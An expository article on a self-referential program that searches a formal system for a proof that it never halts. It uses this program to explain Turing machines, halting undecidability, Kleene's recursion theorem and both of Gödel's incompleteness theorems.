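# Programs that search for a proof that they never halt, and what they show about the limits of formal verification

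## What do halting, proof and formal system mean?

Z is a program that goes through all the proofs of a formal system F, one after another, and halts if and only if it finds a proof that Z never halts. If F is free of contradictions, Z never halts, but F contains no proof of this.

Z builds on two results from the 1930s. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that formal systems that can do a modest amount of arithmetic contain statements they can neither prove nor refute. (J. Barkley Rosser later showed that this result only requires the system to be free of contradiction.) In 1936 Alan Turing defined mechanical computation exactly, which turned "this program never halts" into a mathematical statement that one can try to prove. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (Michel, 2009), a survey of small machines that run for a very long time, gives Z as an example of a machine that never halts, although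 the standard theories of mathematics cannot prove this. Formal verification means proving that a program behaves as intended, and some writers have concluded from such examples that nobody can formally verify AI agents.

### Turing machines

Z could be a program in any ordinary programming language, but logicians usually state results about programs for a simpler device, the Turing machine, which *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) introduced. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. For each pair of state and scanned symbol, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move the head by one square, and the state to enter next.

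A Turing machine has an endless tape and no time limit, so a computation never fails because it runs out of space or time. Most computer scientists accept that Turing machines can compute anything that programs can, which is why results about these machines apply to programs in general.

A machine halts when its table has no instruction for its current state and the symbol it is reading. Turing's own machines did not halt in this way, because he designed them to print the endless digits of real numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the logician Emil Post introduced halting because he wanted machines that solve problems and so have to finish.

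Here is a machine with two states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 and 1:

| State | Scans 0 | Scans 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, enter B | write 1, move left, enter B |
| B | write 1, move left, enter A | no instruction: halt |

It starts in state A on a tape filled with 0s. The next table tracks the four squares it visits, with the scanned square in bold.

| Steps taken | State | Tape |
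|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 0 **0** 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 0 1 **0** |
| 2 | A | 0 0 **1** 1 |
| 3 | B | 0 **0** 1 1 |
| 4 | A | **0** 1 1 1 |
| 5 | B | 1 **1** 1 1 |

On the sixth step the machine is in state B scanning a 1, finds no instruction, and halts. Six steps is the longest that any halting machine of this size can run from a blank tape. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum for three states as 21, counting the final, halting step. Each row of the trace is a configuration: the state, the position of the head and the contents of the tape. The configuration and the machine's table together determine the next configuration, so a run involves no choice or chance.

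If we change one entry so that state A, on scanning a 0, writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A, the machine never halts. Each move puts the head on a fresh 0, so the same instruction applies again. This short argument is a proof that the machine never halts, because it covers all the steps at once. Watching the machine run could not establish this, however long we watched.

### Formal systems and the list of their proofs

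A formal system gives "proof" an exact meaning, as Turing did for "computation". It consists of axioms, which are sentences accepted without proof, and rules for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, a simple system might have only the axiom "0 is even" and the rule that "n + 2 is even" follows from "n is even". In this system, the sequence "0 is even", "2 is even", "4 is even" is a proof that 4 is even.

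Checking a proof has to be mechanical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as one where an algorithm can recognise the axioms and the legitimate uses of each rule, and can therefore tell whether a given sequence of sentences is a proof. Without this requirement, Trevisan (2015) explains in *Notes on Unprovable Statements*, one could set up a system in which the words "it's trivial" count as a proof of every true statement. Every true statement would then have a proof, but nobody could use a proof to find out whether a statement is true.

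Because checking is mechanical, a program can list every proof there is. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describe the crudest method. Take all strings of length 1, then all strings of length 2, and so on, and run the checker on each. There are only finitely many strings of a given length, so the program gets through each length eventually, and since every proof is a finite string, every proof turns up at some point. The method is hopelessly slow. With an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000, and a serious proof is usually longer than that. But Z has unlimited time, and all its construction needs is that the search misses nothing. (One can also start from the axioms and apply the rules in every possible way, as Yedidia and Aaronson describe in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set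 Theory* (2016). The same theorems come out in a different order.)

A program that lists every provable sentence doesn't necessarily give us a way to decide whether a given sentence is provable. The search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but otherwise it runs forever, and an observer can never conclude from the search alone that a proof won't appear later.

For Z to make sense, F must also have sentences about programs, which the toy system lacks. Systems of arithmetic don't mention programs either, but one can code a machine's table and each of its configurations as numbers, and express "this configuration follows from that one" as a relation between numbers. "Machine M halts" then becomes a sentence of arithmetic, and a program can write that sentence down for any M it receives. The coding needs both addition and multiplication. Arithmetic with addition alone, known as Presburger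 arithmetic, is too weak for it, and an algorithm can decide whether any given sentence of Presburger arithmetic is true. The requirement that F be "strong enough" is therefore modest, but some useful systems don't meet it.

### PA, ZF and ZFC

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. For every property φ that one can write in the language of arithmetic, PA has the axiom

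φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x + 1)) → ∀x φ(x).

In words, if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. This gives infinitely many axioms, one for each φ, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence has the required form, so the checker still works. Induction also lets PA handle the machine that keeps moving to the right. The proof shows that the machine is in state A scanning a 0 after 0 steps, and that if this holds after n steps, it holds after n + 1.

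Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) has axioms about sets and builds numbers, functions and all other mathematical objects from sets. ZFC adds the axiom of choice, which says that, given any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick a member from each set at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ZFC as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, so a statement about a program is more striking if ZFC cannot settle it than if PA cannot but ZFC can. Z is a recipe that works for any of these systems, and choosing PA as F gives a different program from choosing ZFC.

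### A halting run is already a proof

If a machine halts, F can prove that it does, and finding a proof takes no ingenuity. The proof lists the machine's configurations step by step. The first line is the starting configuration, each later line follows from the one before it by the machine's table, and the last line is a configuration for which the table has no instruction. For the two-state machine above, the trace is nearly the whole proof and only needs to be translated into F's language. The University of Waterloo notes sketch this argument, which uses so little arithmetic that it works even in PA without induction.

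Logicians call this property Σ1-completeness: whenever a program really halts, F proves that it does. The label comes from the form of the sentence. A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is a number n such that …", followed by a condition that a computer can check for any given n in finite time. "M halts" fits, because it amounts to "there is a number n such that M halts at step n". If F ⊢ φ abbreviates "F proves φ", Σ1-completeness for programs reads

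M halts ⟹ F ⊢ "M halts".

The proof can be enormous. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, so its written-out run has about that many lines. Blanchard and colleagues also report a six-state machine that halts after more steps than a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. That run is too long to write out in this universe, but it is finite, which is all that Σ1-completeness requires.

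A run that never ends provides no such proof. A million steps without halting don't rule out halting on the next. Sometimes a finite part of the run is enough to prove that the machine never halts. If the same configuration occurs twice, the machine must repeat itself forever, and Trevisan lists the ability to prove this as a separate assumption about the formal system. But the machine that keeps moving right never repeats a configuration, because its head is always in a new position. Proving that it runs forever takes a general argument, and there is no guarantee that every endless run has one.

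The five-state machines show how hard such arguments can get. Blanchard and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to settle whether each of 181,385,789 of them halts. General methods handled nearly all of them, but thirteen machines that never halt needed individual proofs. One of these, nicknamed Skelet #1, enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another, Skelet #17, takes almost 7,000 lines. This success cannot extend to every machine, because no program can determine for all machines whether they halt.

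Whether a machine halts can also depend on an unsolved problem in ordinary mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine tests these even numbers in turn and halts at the first one that is not such a sum. The machine runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true, so a halt would refute the conjecture, but watching the machine run for any finite time would not prove it.

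### Consistent, Σ1-sound, sound

Nothing so far prevents F from proving false statements. Logicians distinguish several degrees of trustworthiness for formal systems, and arguments about Z depend on which one we assume.

F is consistent if it proves no contradiction, meaning it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Checking a given proof for a contradiction does not require knowing what its sentences are about. An inconsistent system is useless because, in standard logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. The statement that F is consistent is about which strings are F-proofs, so F's own language can express it. This statement is usually called Con(F).

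F is sound if everything it proves about the ordinary whole numbers, and so about programs, is true. Between the two lies Σ1-soundness, which some authors call 1-consistency: whenever F proves that a program halts, the program really does halt. This is the converse of Σ1-completeness, and unlike Σ1-completeness it does not come for free. In order of strength,

sound ⟹ Σ1-sound ⟹ consistent.

The last step holds because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including false ones of the form "M halts". Neither arrow reverses. A Σ1-sound system can still prove a false statement of a more complicated kind, for instance that a certain program runs forever on at least one of its inputs. And a consistent system can fail to be Σ1-sound. Fritz (2018), in an appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras*, points out that there are consistent systems which prove their own inconsistency.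 Such a system proves that a program searching it for a contradiction will halt, when in fact the program searches forever. It gets away with this because it never proves of any particular step that the program halts there. (Its axioms leave room for "nonstandard" numbers, larger than every ordinary one.)

Trusting a proof that a program never halts requires a weaker assumption about F than trusting a proof that it halts. Consistency alone guarantees that every proof in F of "M never halts" is correct, as Fritz notes. If M did halt, F would also prove "M halts", by Σ1-completeness, and would therefore be inconsistent. Trusting a proof of "M halts" requires Σ1-soundness.

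A sentence is independent of F if F proves neither the sentence nor its negation. Many texts say "undecidable", but that word also describes problems that no program can solve in every instance, so "independent" is clearer. Independence is relative to a system, since adding the sentence to F as an axiom gives a system that proves it in one line. An independent sentence can still be true or false. For example, if "M halts" is independent of F, then M runs forever, because if M halted, the steps of its run would give a proof in F that it halts.

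## How is a program built that looks for a proof that it never halts?

Z comes from the same argument that shows no program can decide halting. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, for instance by length and then alphabetically, and run each of them on each whole number as input. The outcomes fill an endless table. Its top left corner might look like this (the entries are invented):

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
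|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **halts** | never halts | halts | halts |
| Program 2 | never halts | **never halts** | halts | never halts |
| Program 3 | halts | halts | **halts** | never halts |
| Program 4 | never halts | halts | never halts | **never halts** |

The diagonal, in bold, shows what each program does when its input is its own number. Reversing every entry on it gives a new row: never halts, halts, never halts, halts, and so on. No program has this row, because program 1 differs from it at input 1, program 2 at input 2, and every other program at its own number. This trick, called diagonalisation, goes back to Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century work on infinite sets.

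### No program decides halting

Suppose somebody had a program `halts(i, x)` that always finishes and correctly answers "yes" or "no" to the question whether program i halts on input x. They could then write a short program D:

```
D, on input i:
    if halts(i, i) = "yes":  loop forever
    if halts(i, i) = "no":   halt
```

D's row in the table is the reversed diagonal, which we just saw no program can have. The contradiction also appears if we run D on its own number, d. If D halts on d, then `halts(d, d)` answers "yes", and D loops forever. If D doesn't halt on d, the answer is "no", and D halts. Both cases are impossible, and we assumed only that `halts` exists, so it can't exist.

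The theorem shows that no single program can be right about every case, but any particular case, or even a very long list of them, might still be settled by methods invented along the way, as with the five-state machines. Turing made a similar remark about an uncomputable sequence he had defined. As far as anyone knew, he said, people might be able to calculate any given number of its digits, but not by a uniform process, and sooner or later they would need an essentially new method to get more.

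Turing's 1936 argument differed from this proof in two ways, though people usually credit him with the proof. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many examples of this attribution. His argument was about machines that print infinitely many digits, which he called "circle-free", rather than machines that halt. He proved that no machine can determine which machines are circle-free. He also avoided reversing the diagonal. He considered a proof that did so "perfectly sound", but worried that it might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong".

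His own proof copies the diagonal instead. He assumes there is a tester that always tells correctly whether a machine is circle-free, and uses it to build a machine H. H goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3, … and applies the tester to the machine with each number. It copies the first digit of the first machine that passes, the second digit of the second, and so on, computing as many of each machine's digits as it needs. Each stage finishes, because a machine that passes will always produce the digit H needs. So H prints digits forever, and it must pass the test too.

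Suppose H is the fiftieth machine that the tester approves. To print its fiftieth digit, H must compute the first fifty digits of its own output and copy the last one. It can compute the first forty-nine, but the only way to find the fiftieth is to follow this same instruction again, so H never gets past this point. It therefore prints only forty-nine digits, and the tester was wrong to approve it.

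In Turing's argument, H gets stuck because it has to run itself to work out its own behaviour, and that run has to do the same, without end. The argument doesn't use an artificial twist that makes a machine do the opposite of a prediction, a difference Sayama points out in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*.

Turing then proved a second result, that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine M ever prints a 0. If such a test existed, one could apply it to M, then to a copy of M whose first 0 is replaced with another symbol, then to a copy with its first two 0s replaced, and so on. Let G be a machine that does all this and prints a 0 if it finds a copy that never prints a 0. Then G never prints a 0 exactly when M prints infinitely many, so applying the test to G would tell us whether M does. The same method works for the digit 1, and together the two answers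 would tell us whether M is circle-free, which no machine can determine. Deciding whether a machine ever prints a 0 is nearly the same problem as deciding whether it halts, since it is easy to alter a machine so that it halts when it would have printed its first 0.

### Some program escapes F

Suppose that F is sound and that, for each program i and input x, F proves either "program i halts on x" or "program i never halts on x". Then a program could decide halting by going through the F-proofs one after another until it finds a proof of one of the two sentences, and giving the corresponding answer. The search would always end because F proves one of the sentences, and the answer would always be right because F is sound. But no program decides halting, so if F is sound, there must be some program and input for which F proves neither sentence.

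Kleene made this argument in a couple of sentences in *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers* (1943). Because F is Σ1-complete, the program whose halting F leaves undecided must run forever, though F cannot prove that it does.

Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, uses a weaker assumption, that F is consistent. His attempted halting decider runs program i on x while searching F for a proof that program i never halts on x. It answers "yes" if the run ends and "no" if the search succeeds. A "yes" is correct regardless of F, since the program has halted. A "no" is correct if F is consistent, because a consistent F proves no false statement of the form "M never halts". The decider therefore never gives a wrong answer. Since no program can decide halting in every case, there must be some i and x for which the run never ends and the search never succeeds.

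This is already a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Turing had the main ingredient in 1936, but according to Smith's history of the proofs, *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, Turing didn't point out that his methods give a new route to Gödel's result. Smith could not say who first made the connection explicitly.

The argument shows that F misses some program, but not which one. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, presents it as the elegant proof that a computer scientist would expect. He then looks for another, partly because this one doesn't lead naturally to Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

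### Finding the program that escapes

We can find the missing program by asking where Avigad's attempted decider breaks down. The proof that halting is undecidable shows how to defeat any would-be decider, by building its diagonal program D. So take D and put the attempted decider where `halts` used to be. On input i, D now does the following:

1. It runs program i on input i and, at the same time, searches F for a proof that program i never halts on i.
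2. If the run ends first, D loops forever.
3. If the proof turns up first, D halts.

If F is consistent, the run and the search cannot both succeed. D therefore halts in exactly those cases where F contains the proof, and we can drop the simulated run without changing when D halts. What remains is a simpler program. It also has a number in the list, so call it T_j, where T_i is the program with number i:

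T_j halts on i if and only if F proves "T_i never halts on i".

Now take i = j:

T_j halts on j if and only if F proves "T_j never halts on j".

When run on j, T_j searches for a proof in F that T_j never halts on j, and it halts only if it finds one. *Generating a Theorem that is True but Unprovable* (2011), a one-page UNC handout for a computer science course, argues from the soundness of F. If T_j halted on j, F would have proved something false. So T_j never halts on j, and F has no proof of this, because T_j would halt if there were one.

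This recipe requires only F's proof checker, not any insight into F. The checker goes into the text of T_j as a subroutine, and once the text is complete we can look up its number j. A program could take any proof checker and print the corresponding T_j.

Two papers from the 1940s, the first by Kleene, established that this works for every F. For any formal system that proves statements of the form "program a never halts on input a" only when they are true, Kleene's method gives a number f such that "program f never halts on input f" is true but the system cannot prove it. (Kleene wrote about recursive functions, not programs, but the translation is direct.) This f is the number of T_j, the program that takes a number a and searches for the smallest number that codes a proof that program a never halts on input a. Smith notes that Kleene isn't explicit about how to find f, and fills in the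 steps.

Kleene was struck that the argument doesn't depend on why anyone believes the system's axioms. He imagined an omniscient number theorist who could see infinitely many facts at once and devise far stronger systems than we can. If this person gave us a correct system and told us how it works but not why, we could still check its proofs, so the same method would give us a truth that the system can't prove. This truth always has the same form, and a stronger F changes only the number f.

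Post, in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944), reached the same construction from a different starting point. He numbered the mechanical processes that generate sets of numbers one member at a time, so that set m is the set generated by process m. "The number n is in set m" then corresponds to "program m halts on n": if it is true, we eventually find out, but if it is false, we may wait forever. Suppose a system F generates statements of the form "n is not in set m", and all of them are true. Post defined S as the set of every n for which F generates "n is not in set n". A mechanical process can generate S by running F, so S has a number, v. If v were in S, F would have generated "v is not in set v", which would be false because set v is S. Hence v is not in S, and F never generates the true statement "v is not in set v".

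Post stressed that one can find this statement from the rules of F. Adding it to F gives a larger system that is still always right, and the same construction then gives another true statement that the larger system cannot prove. Post called sets with such a procedure "creative", and concluded that mathematical thinking is, and must remain, essentially creative.

*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states the result in modern terms as "Kleene's Theorem". For any consistent theory that contains a certain weak arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list, there is a program, numbered t, that never halts on input t, but the theory cannot prove this. The paper calls the proof "very cute" and says it deserves more recognition.

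### How a program gets hold of its own text

T_j is almost Z, but it needs an input. We can remove the input by writing a program that first puts j on the blank tape and then starts T_j. This new program searches for a proof about T_j on j rather than about itself. The difference is small, because the new program halts exactly when T_j halts on j, and F can prove that. Still, Z is supposed to search for a proof that *Z* never halts, and it needs its own text to write down that sentence.

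This seems to invite an infinite regress. A program that contained a full copy of its text would have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on. On an ordinary computer, a program could open the file in which it is stored, but a Turing machine has no files. A way out is to store an incomplete copy and use it twice. Here is an example in English:

> Write down the following text, and then write it again in quotation marks: "Write down the following text, and then write it again in quotation marks:"

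Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the instruction itself. The text in quotation marks is only half of the whole, but by writing it once without the marks and once with them, we get both halves. The same idea works in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The output is exactly these two lines. Programmers call such a program a quine.

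Instead of printing its text, the program can keep it and do something else with it:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

After the second line runs, `me` contains the complete text of the program. The third line prints the length of that text, which is 67 characters including the two line breaks. We could replace the third line with any other computation on `me`, as long as we make the same change in the template.

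Kleene proved in 1938 that this is always possible. His result, the second recursion theorem, has become one of the basic tools of computability theory, but he didn't make much of it at the time. *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem* (2010), by the logician Yiannis Moschovakis, notes that Kleene stated it without fanfare and proved it in the last two lines of one section of a short paper. It says that for every program p with two inputs there is a program q such that, for every r,

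q on input r does the same as p on inputs q and r.

We can write p to take a program's text as its first input, and the theorem gives us a program q that behaves like p when p is given the text of q.

The proof is short, and its main idea, as *The Recursion Theorem*, an online chapter on computability, explains, is to look for a q that is the output of some program on its own text. Let g be a program that takes the text of any program x and outputs the text of the following program:

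"On input r, run x on the text of x and call the output y. Then run p on y and r."

The program g only writes this text and doesn't run it, so g always finishes. Now give g its own text as input, and call the output q. On input r, q follows its instructions with g in place of x, so it runs g on the text of g and calls the output y. That output is q by definition, so y is the text of q. Then q runs p on y and r, as we wanted.

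So a machine can start without its own description on the tape, because it produces that description during the first part of its run, according to lecture notes from the University of South Carolina. The theorem gives every program access to its own code, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, even if neither the programming language nor the operating system has a special command for this.

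### The program Z

We can now write Z. Maimon and Matos (2014), in *Versions of Gödel's incompleteness Theorem*, describe it in three steps: get your own code, search the system for a proof that this code never halts, and halt if you find one. With the search written out, it looks like this:

```
 1  program Z:
 2      me = the text of this program
 3      target = the F-sentence "the program me never halts"
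 4      for length = 1, 2, 3, ...:
 5          for each string p of that length:
 6              if p is not a proof in F:
 7                  go on to the next string
 8              if the last line of p is target:
 9                  halt
10              go on to the next string
```

Line 1 gives the program its name. Z takes no input, so there is only one run to consider.

Line 2 uses the recursion theorem. In a real program, line 2 would be a template and an instruction to fill in the template, as in the Python example. The template would contain all the other lines of Z.

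Line 3 writes "Z never halts" in F's language. If F is PA, this is a very long sentence about whole numbers. Z can write the sentence without determining whether it is true.

Lines 4 and 5 are the crude search through all strings, shortest first, which reaches every proof in F unless Z halts before that.

Line 6, the part of Z that depends most on the choice of F, runs F's proof checker on the string. Nearly all strings are gibberish and fail the check, and line 7 then moves on to the next string.

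When a proof is correct, line 8 checks whether its last line, the theorem it proves, matches the target symbol by symbol. A proof of a different sentence with the same meaning doesn't count.

Z can halt only at line 9. If the theorem is different, line 10 sends Z on to the next string, and the list of strings has no end.

Strengthening F by adding "Z never halts" as an axiom doesn't change Z, which still uses the old checker in line 6. If we replace that checker with the new one, we get a second program, which looks for a proof that this second program never halts. The new axiom isn't such a proof, because it is about Z.

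Either route to Z works. Maimon and Matos remark that the proofs of Gödel's theorem that go through the halting problem all lead to this program. The construction is also close to Gödel's own from 1931. Avigad points out that Gödel's sentence amounts to "I am not provable", while the sentence here amounts to "the search for a proof of me never halts". Gödel's was much harder to construct because nobody had yet defined a general notion of a program. In Oberhoff's view, the difficult part of Gödel's work was expressing computation in systems whose statements are only about numbers, and the incompleteness theorems followed easily from that.

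### A run on an invented list

For example, suppose that F's first six proofs, in the order Z reaches them, prove the theorems below. This example omits the strings that fail the check in line 6. No real system has such short and varied proofs at the start of its list.

| Proof | Theorem | Is it the target? | What Z does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 = 0 | no | goes on |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | no | goes on |
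| 3 | There is no largest prime number | no | goes on |
| 4 | The machine that only moves right never halts | no | goes on |
| 5 | Z never halts | yes | halts |
| 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | – | never gets here |

The fourth theorem is also about never halting, but it concerns a different machine, so the comparison in line 8 fails. The fifth theorem matches the target, so Z halts.

Z has halted, and a list of its steps is a proof in F of "Z halts". But the fifth theorem is "Z never halts", so F proves both a sentence and its negation, which makes F inconsistent.

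None of this appears in the six theorems, because the proof of "Z halts" has to record the whole run, including the check of every string up to the fifth proof. It is therefore far longer than any proof in the table and comes much later in F's list, long after the point where Z stops. So if F is consistent, "Z never halts" cannot be anywhere on its list, and Z never reaches line 9.

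## Why does Z never halt, and why can its system not prove it?

On the invented list, Z halted because F contained a proof of "Z never halts", and F turned out to be inconsistent. If F is consistent, Z runs forever and F has no proof that it does. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, F also has no proof that Z halts. Proving these claims separately helps because their assumptions differ.

### Z never halts, and F does not prove it

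If Z halts, it has found an F-proof of "Z never halts", and by Σ1-completeness F also proves "Z halts". A consistent F cannot prove both, so if F is consistent, Z never halts.

A consistent F therefore does not prove "Z never halts", because Z's search would find any such proof after finitely many steps and Z would then halt.

If F is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including "Z never halts", so Z finds a proof of that sentence and halts. Therefore, Z never halts if and only if F is consistent.

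### Does F prove that Z halts?

"Z never halts" is independent of F only if F also has no proof of "Z halts", which is true if F is Σ1-sound. A Σ1-sound system is consistent, so Z never halts. Such a system also never proves that a program halts when it doesn't, so F has no proof of "Z halts".

Consistency alone does not stop F from proving the false statement "Z halts". Suppose F is consistent and proves it. When Z's search reaches this proof, line 8 finds that the proof's last line differs from the target, and the search goes on. F would contradict itself only if it also proved "Z never halts". As Oberhoff explains for his version of the program, F proves only something weaker. For every number n, it proves "Z has not halted after n steps" by writing out those steps, but a proof is finite and can't combine infinitely many such results one by one.

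There are consistent systems for which this happens. To construct one, we need Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which we can derive from Z.

### "Z never halts" is a Gödel sentence

Let H be the sentence "Z halts", so that ¬H is "Z never halts". For any sentence φ, let Prov(φ) be the sentence "there is an F-proof of φ", written in F's own language. A Gödel sentence of F is a sentence G for which

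F ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

In words, F proves that G is true if and only if F has no proof of G. With Z we already have such a sentence. Z halts exactly when its search succeeds, and F can prove this by analysing Z's text:

F ⊢ H ↔ Prov(¬H).

Negating both sides gives ¬H ↔ ¬Prov(¬H), which is Gödel's condition with ¬H in place of G.

"Z never halts" is a statement about what a program does. It is connected to its own provability because the program searches for a proof of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about the common explanation that a Gödel sentence means "I am not provable", because the sentence only has to have the same truth value as the statement that it is not provable, not the same meaning.

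### F proves that Z never halts if and only if F is consistent

We saw above that Z never halts if and only if F is consistent. F can prove this too. Each line of the following table is a sentence that F proves:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H ↔ Prov(¬H) | Z halts exactly when it finds a proof of ¬H |
| 2 | H → Prov(H) | writing out a halting run gives a proof of H |
| 3 | Prov(H) ∧ Prov(¬H) → ¬Con(F) | the two proofs together make F inconsistent |
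| 4 | H → ¬Con(F) | lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ¬Con(F) → Prov(¬H) | every sentence follows from a contradiction |
| 6 | ¬Con(F) → H | lines 5 and 1 |
| 7 | H ↔ ¬Con(F) | lines 4 and 6 |
| 8 | ¬H ↔ Con(F) | line 7, with both sides negated |

Line 2 is the hardest to prove. By Σ1-completeness, if Z halts, F proves that it does. Line 2 requires F to prove this fact about itself. F has no particular run to write out, so it needs a general argument about all runs, whatever their length.

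The derivation doesn't assume that F is consistent. It only requires F to contain enough arithmetic for the reasoning.

### The second incompleteness theorem

Suppose F proves Con(F). Then, by line 8, F also proves "Z never halts". Z eventually finds this proof and halts, but Z halts only if F is inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove Con(F), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

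defuse.ca's *A Simple Proof of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Using Turing Machines* (2024) gives essentially this proof for systems such as ZFC, in which it is easy to talk about strings and machines. It claims that anyone who can follow the proof that halting is undecidable can follow this one too.

Even without the theorem, an F-proof of Con(F) would be poor evidence that F is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the statement of its own consistency. The theorem implies that if F contains enough arithmetic, such a proof would show that F is inconsistent.

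The theorem also explains why Z doesn't find our proof that it never halts and halt as a result. In *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, Aaronson asks the same question about a close relative of Z and answers that the proof has a hidden assumption, that F is consistent. F can carry out our whole argument, but that proves only "if F is consistent, then Z never halts", and Z is searching for a proof of "Z never halts" without the condition. To remove the condition, F would have to prove Con(F).

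The UNC handout overlooks this when it argues that humans can produce a truth that the system can't prove, and so don't seem to reason within any fixed logical system. The argument shows people only that Z never halts *if* F is consistent, and F proves that too. If they conclude that Z never halts, they are relying on a belief that F is consistent, which the argument doesn't establish.

### The contradiction searcher

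A simpler program has the same fate as Z. A contradiction searcher goes through all F-proofs and halts if it finds a contradiction, for instance a proof of 0 = 1. It doesn't need its own text, so we can write it without the recursion theorem. By design it halts if and only if F is inconsistent, and F can prove this. Combined with line 7, this gives

F ⊢ "Z halts" ↔ "the contradiction searcher halts".

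So F proves that either both programs halt or neither does, though they need not halt at the same time. On the invented list, Z halted at the fifth proof. A contradiction searcher would still have been running, since none of the theorems so far contradicted another.

Fritz describes how to get an independence result from the contradiction searcher. F settles whether the searcher halts exactly when F settles Con(F), so the second incompleteness theorem applies. Z gives the result more directly, because we needed only Σ1-completeness and the fact that Z would find any such proof to show that F cannot prove "Z never halts".

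### A consistent system that is wrong about its own Z

For the promised example, let F be consistent, and let F' be F with the extra axiom ¬Con(F), "F is inconsistent". Aaronson calls F' a "self-hating theory" when F is PA.

F' is consistent. If adding ¬Con(F) to F led to a contradiction, F would prove Con(F), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

But F' proves that F' is inconsistent. It has "F is inconsistent" as an axiom, and it can prove that a contradiction in F would also be a contradiction in F', because every F-proof is also an F'-proof.

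F' has its own program Z', which runs the proof checker for F' in line 6. The table also applies to F', so F' proves "Z' halts if and only if F' is inconsistent". F' also proves its own inconsistency, so it proves "Z' halts". But F' is consistent, so Z' never halts. The true sentence "Z' never halts" is not independent of F', because F' refutes it.

A consistent system can prove that it contains a contradiction, strange as that may seem. Such a system proves that some number codes the contradiction, but also proves of each ordinary number that it is not the one. Aaronson considers whether the number is smaller than 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The system proves that it isn't, because one could check all the smaller numbers and find no contradiction among them. The same happens with any other bound we choose.

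The axioms don't describe only the ordinary numbers. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent system of this kind has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. A model of F' contains nonstandard numbers as well as the ordinary ones, and one of these nonstandard numbers serves as the code of a contradiction. In this model Z' halts after a nonstandard number of steps, which no actual run of Z' ever reaches.

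Systems like F' also have Gödel sentences that are false. The sentence "0 = 1" is one of them. F' proves that 0 = 1 is false, and it also proves Prov(0 = 1), where Prov now refers to F'-proofs, since this is what its own inconsistency amounts to. Both sides of

0 = 1 ↔ ¬Prov(0 = 1)

are therefore refutable in F', so F' proves that they are equivalent. This is a special case of a theorem that Assadi and Salehi (2020), in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences*, prove for systems that prove their own inconsistency.

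So we can't conclude that a sentence is true merely because a consistent system proves it equivalent to its own unprovability. The equivalence also has to be true. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) points out that this is easy to ensure for sentences built by Gödel's standard method, but that the equivalence isn't true for every Gödel sentence. For Z it is true because of how the program works, whether or not F proves anything false, so F's consistency is enough to guarantee that "Z never halts" is true.

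### Gödel's ω-consistency

Gödel had the same difficulty in 1931. He first sketched his proof for systems that prove only true statements, then replaced this condition with one he called ω-consistency and described as "purely formal and much weaker". A system is ω-consistent if there is no property φ for which it proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … and also proves that not every number has φ.

F' violates this condition. Let φ(n) be "Z' has not halted after n steps". F' proves φ(n) for each n, by writing out the first n steps of the run, but it also proves "Z' halts", which means that φ(n) is false for some n.

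The same reasoning works for any machine M that never halts. If F proves "M halts", F is not ω-consistent, because it also proves for each n that M has not halted after n steps. So every ω-consistent system is Σ1-sound, and ω-consistency is enough to ensure that F doesn't prove "Z halts".

It is sufficient but stronger than necessary, and so is Σ1-soundness. By line 7, F proves "Z halts" exactly when F proves ¬Con(F), so "Z never halts" is independent of F if and only if F does not prove its own inconsistency. According to Salehi's *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022), Gödel mentioned on the last page of his paper that an equivalent condition suffices.

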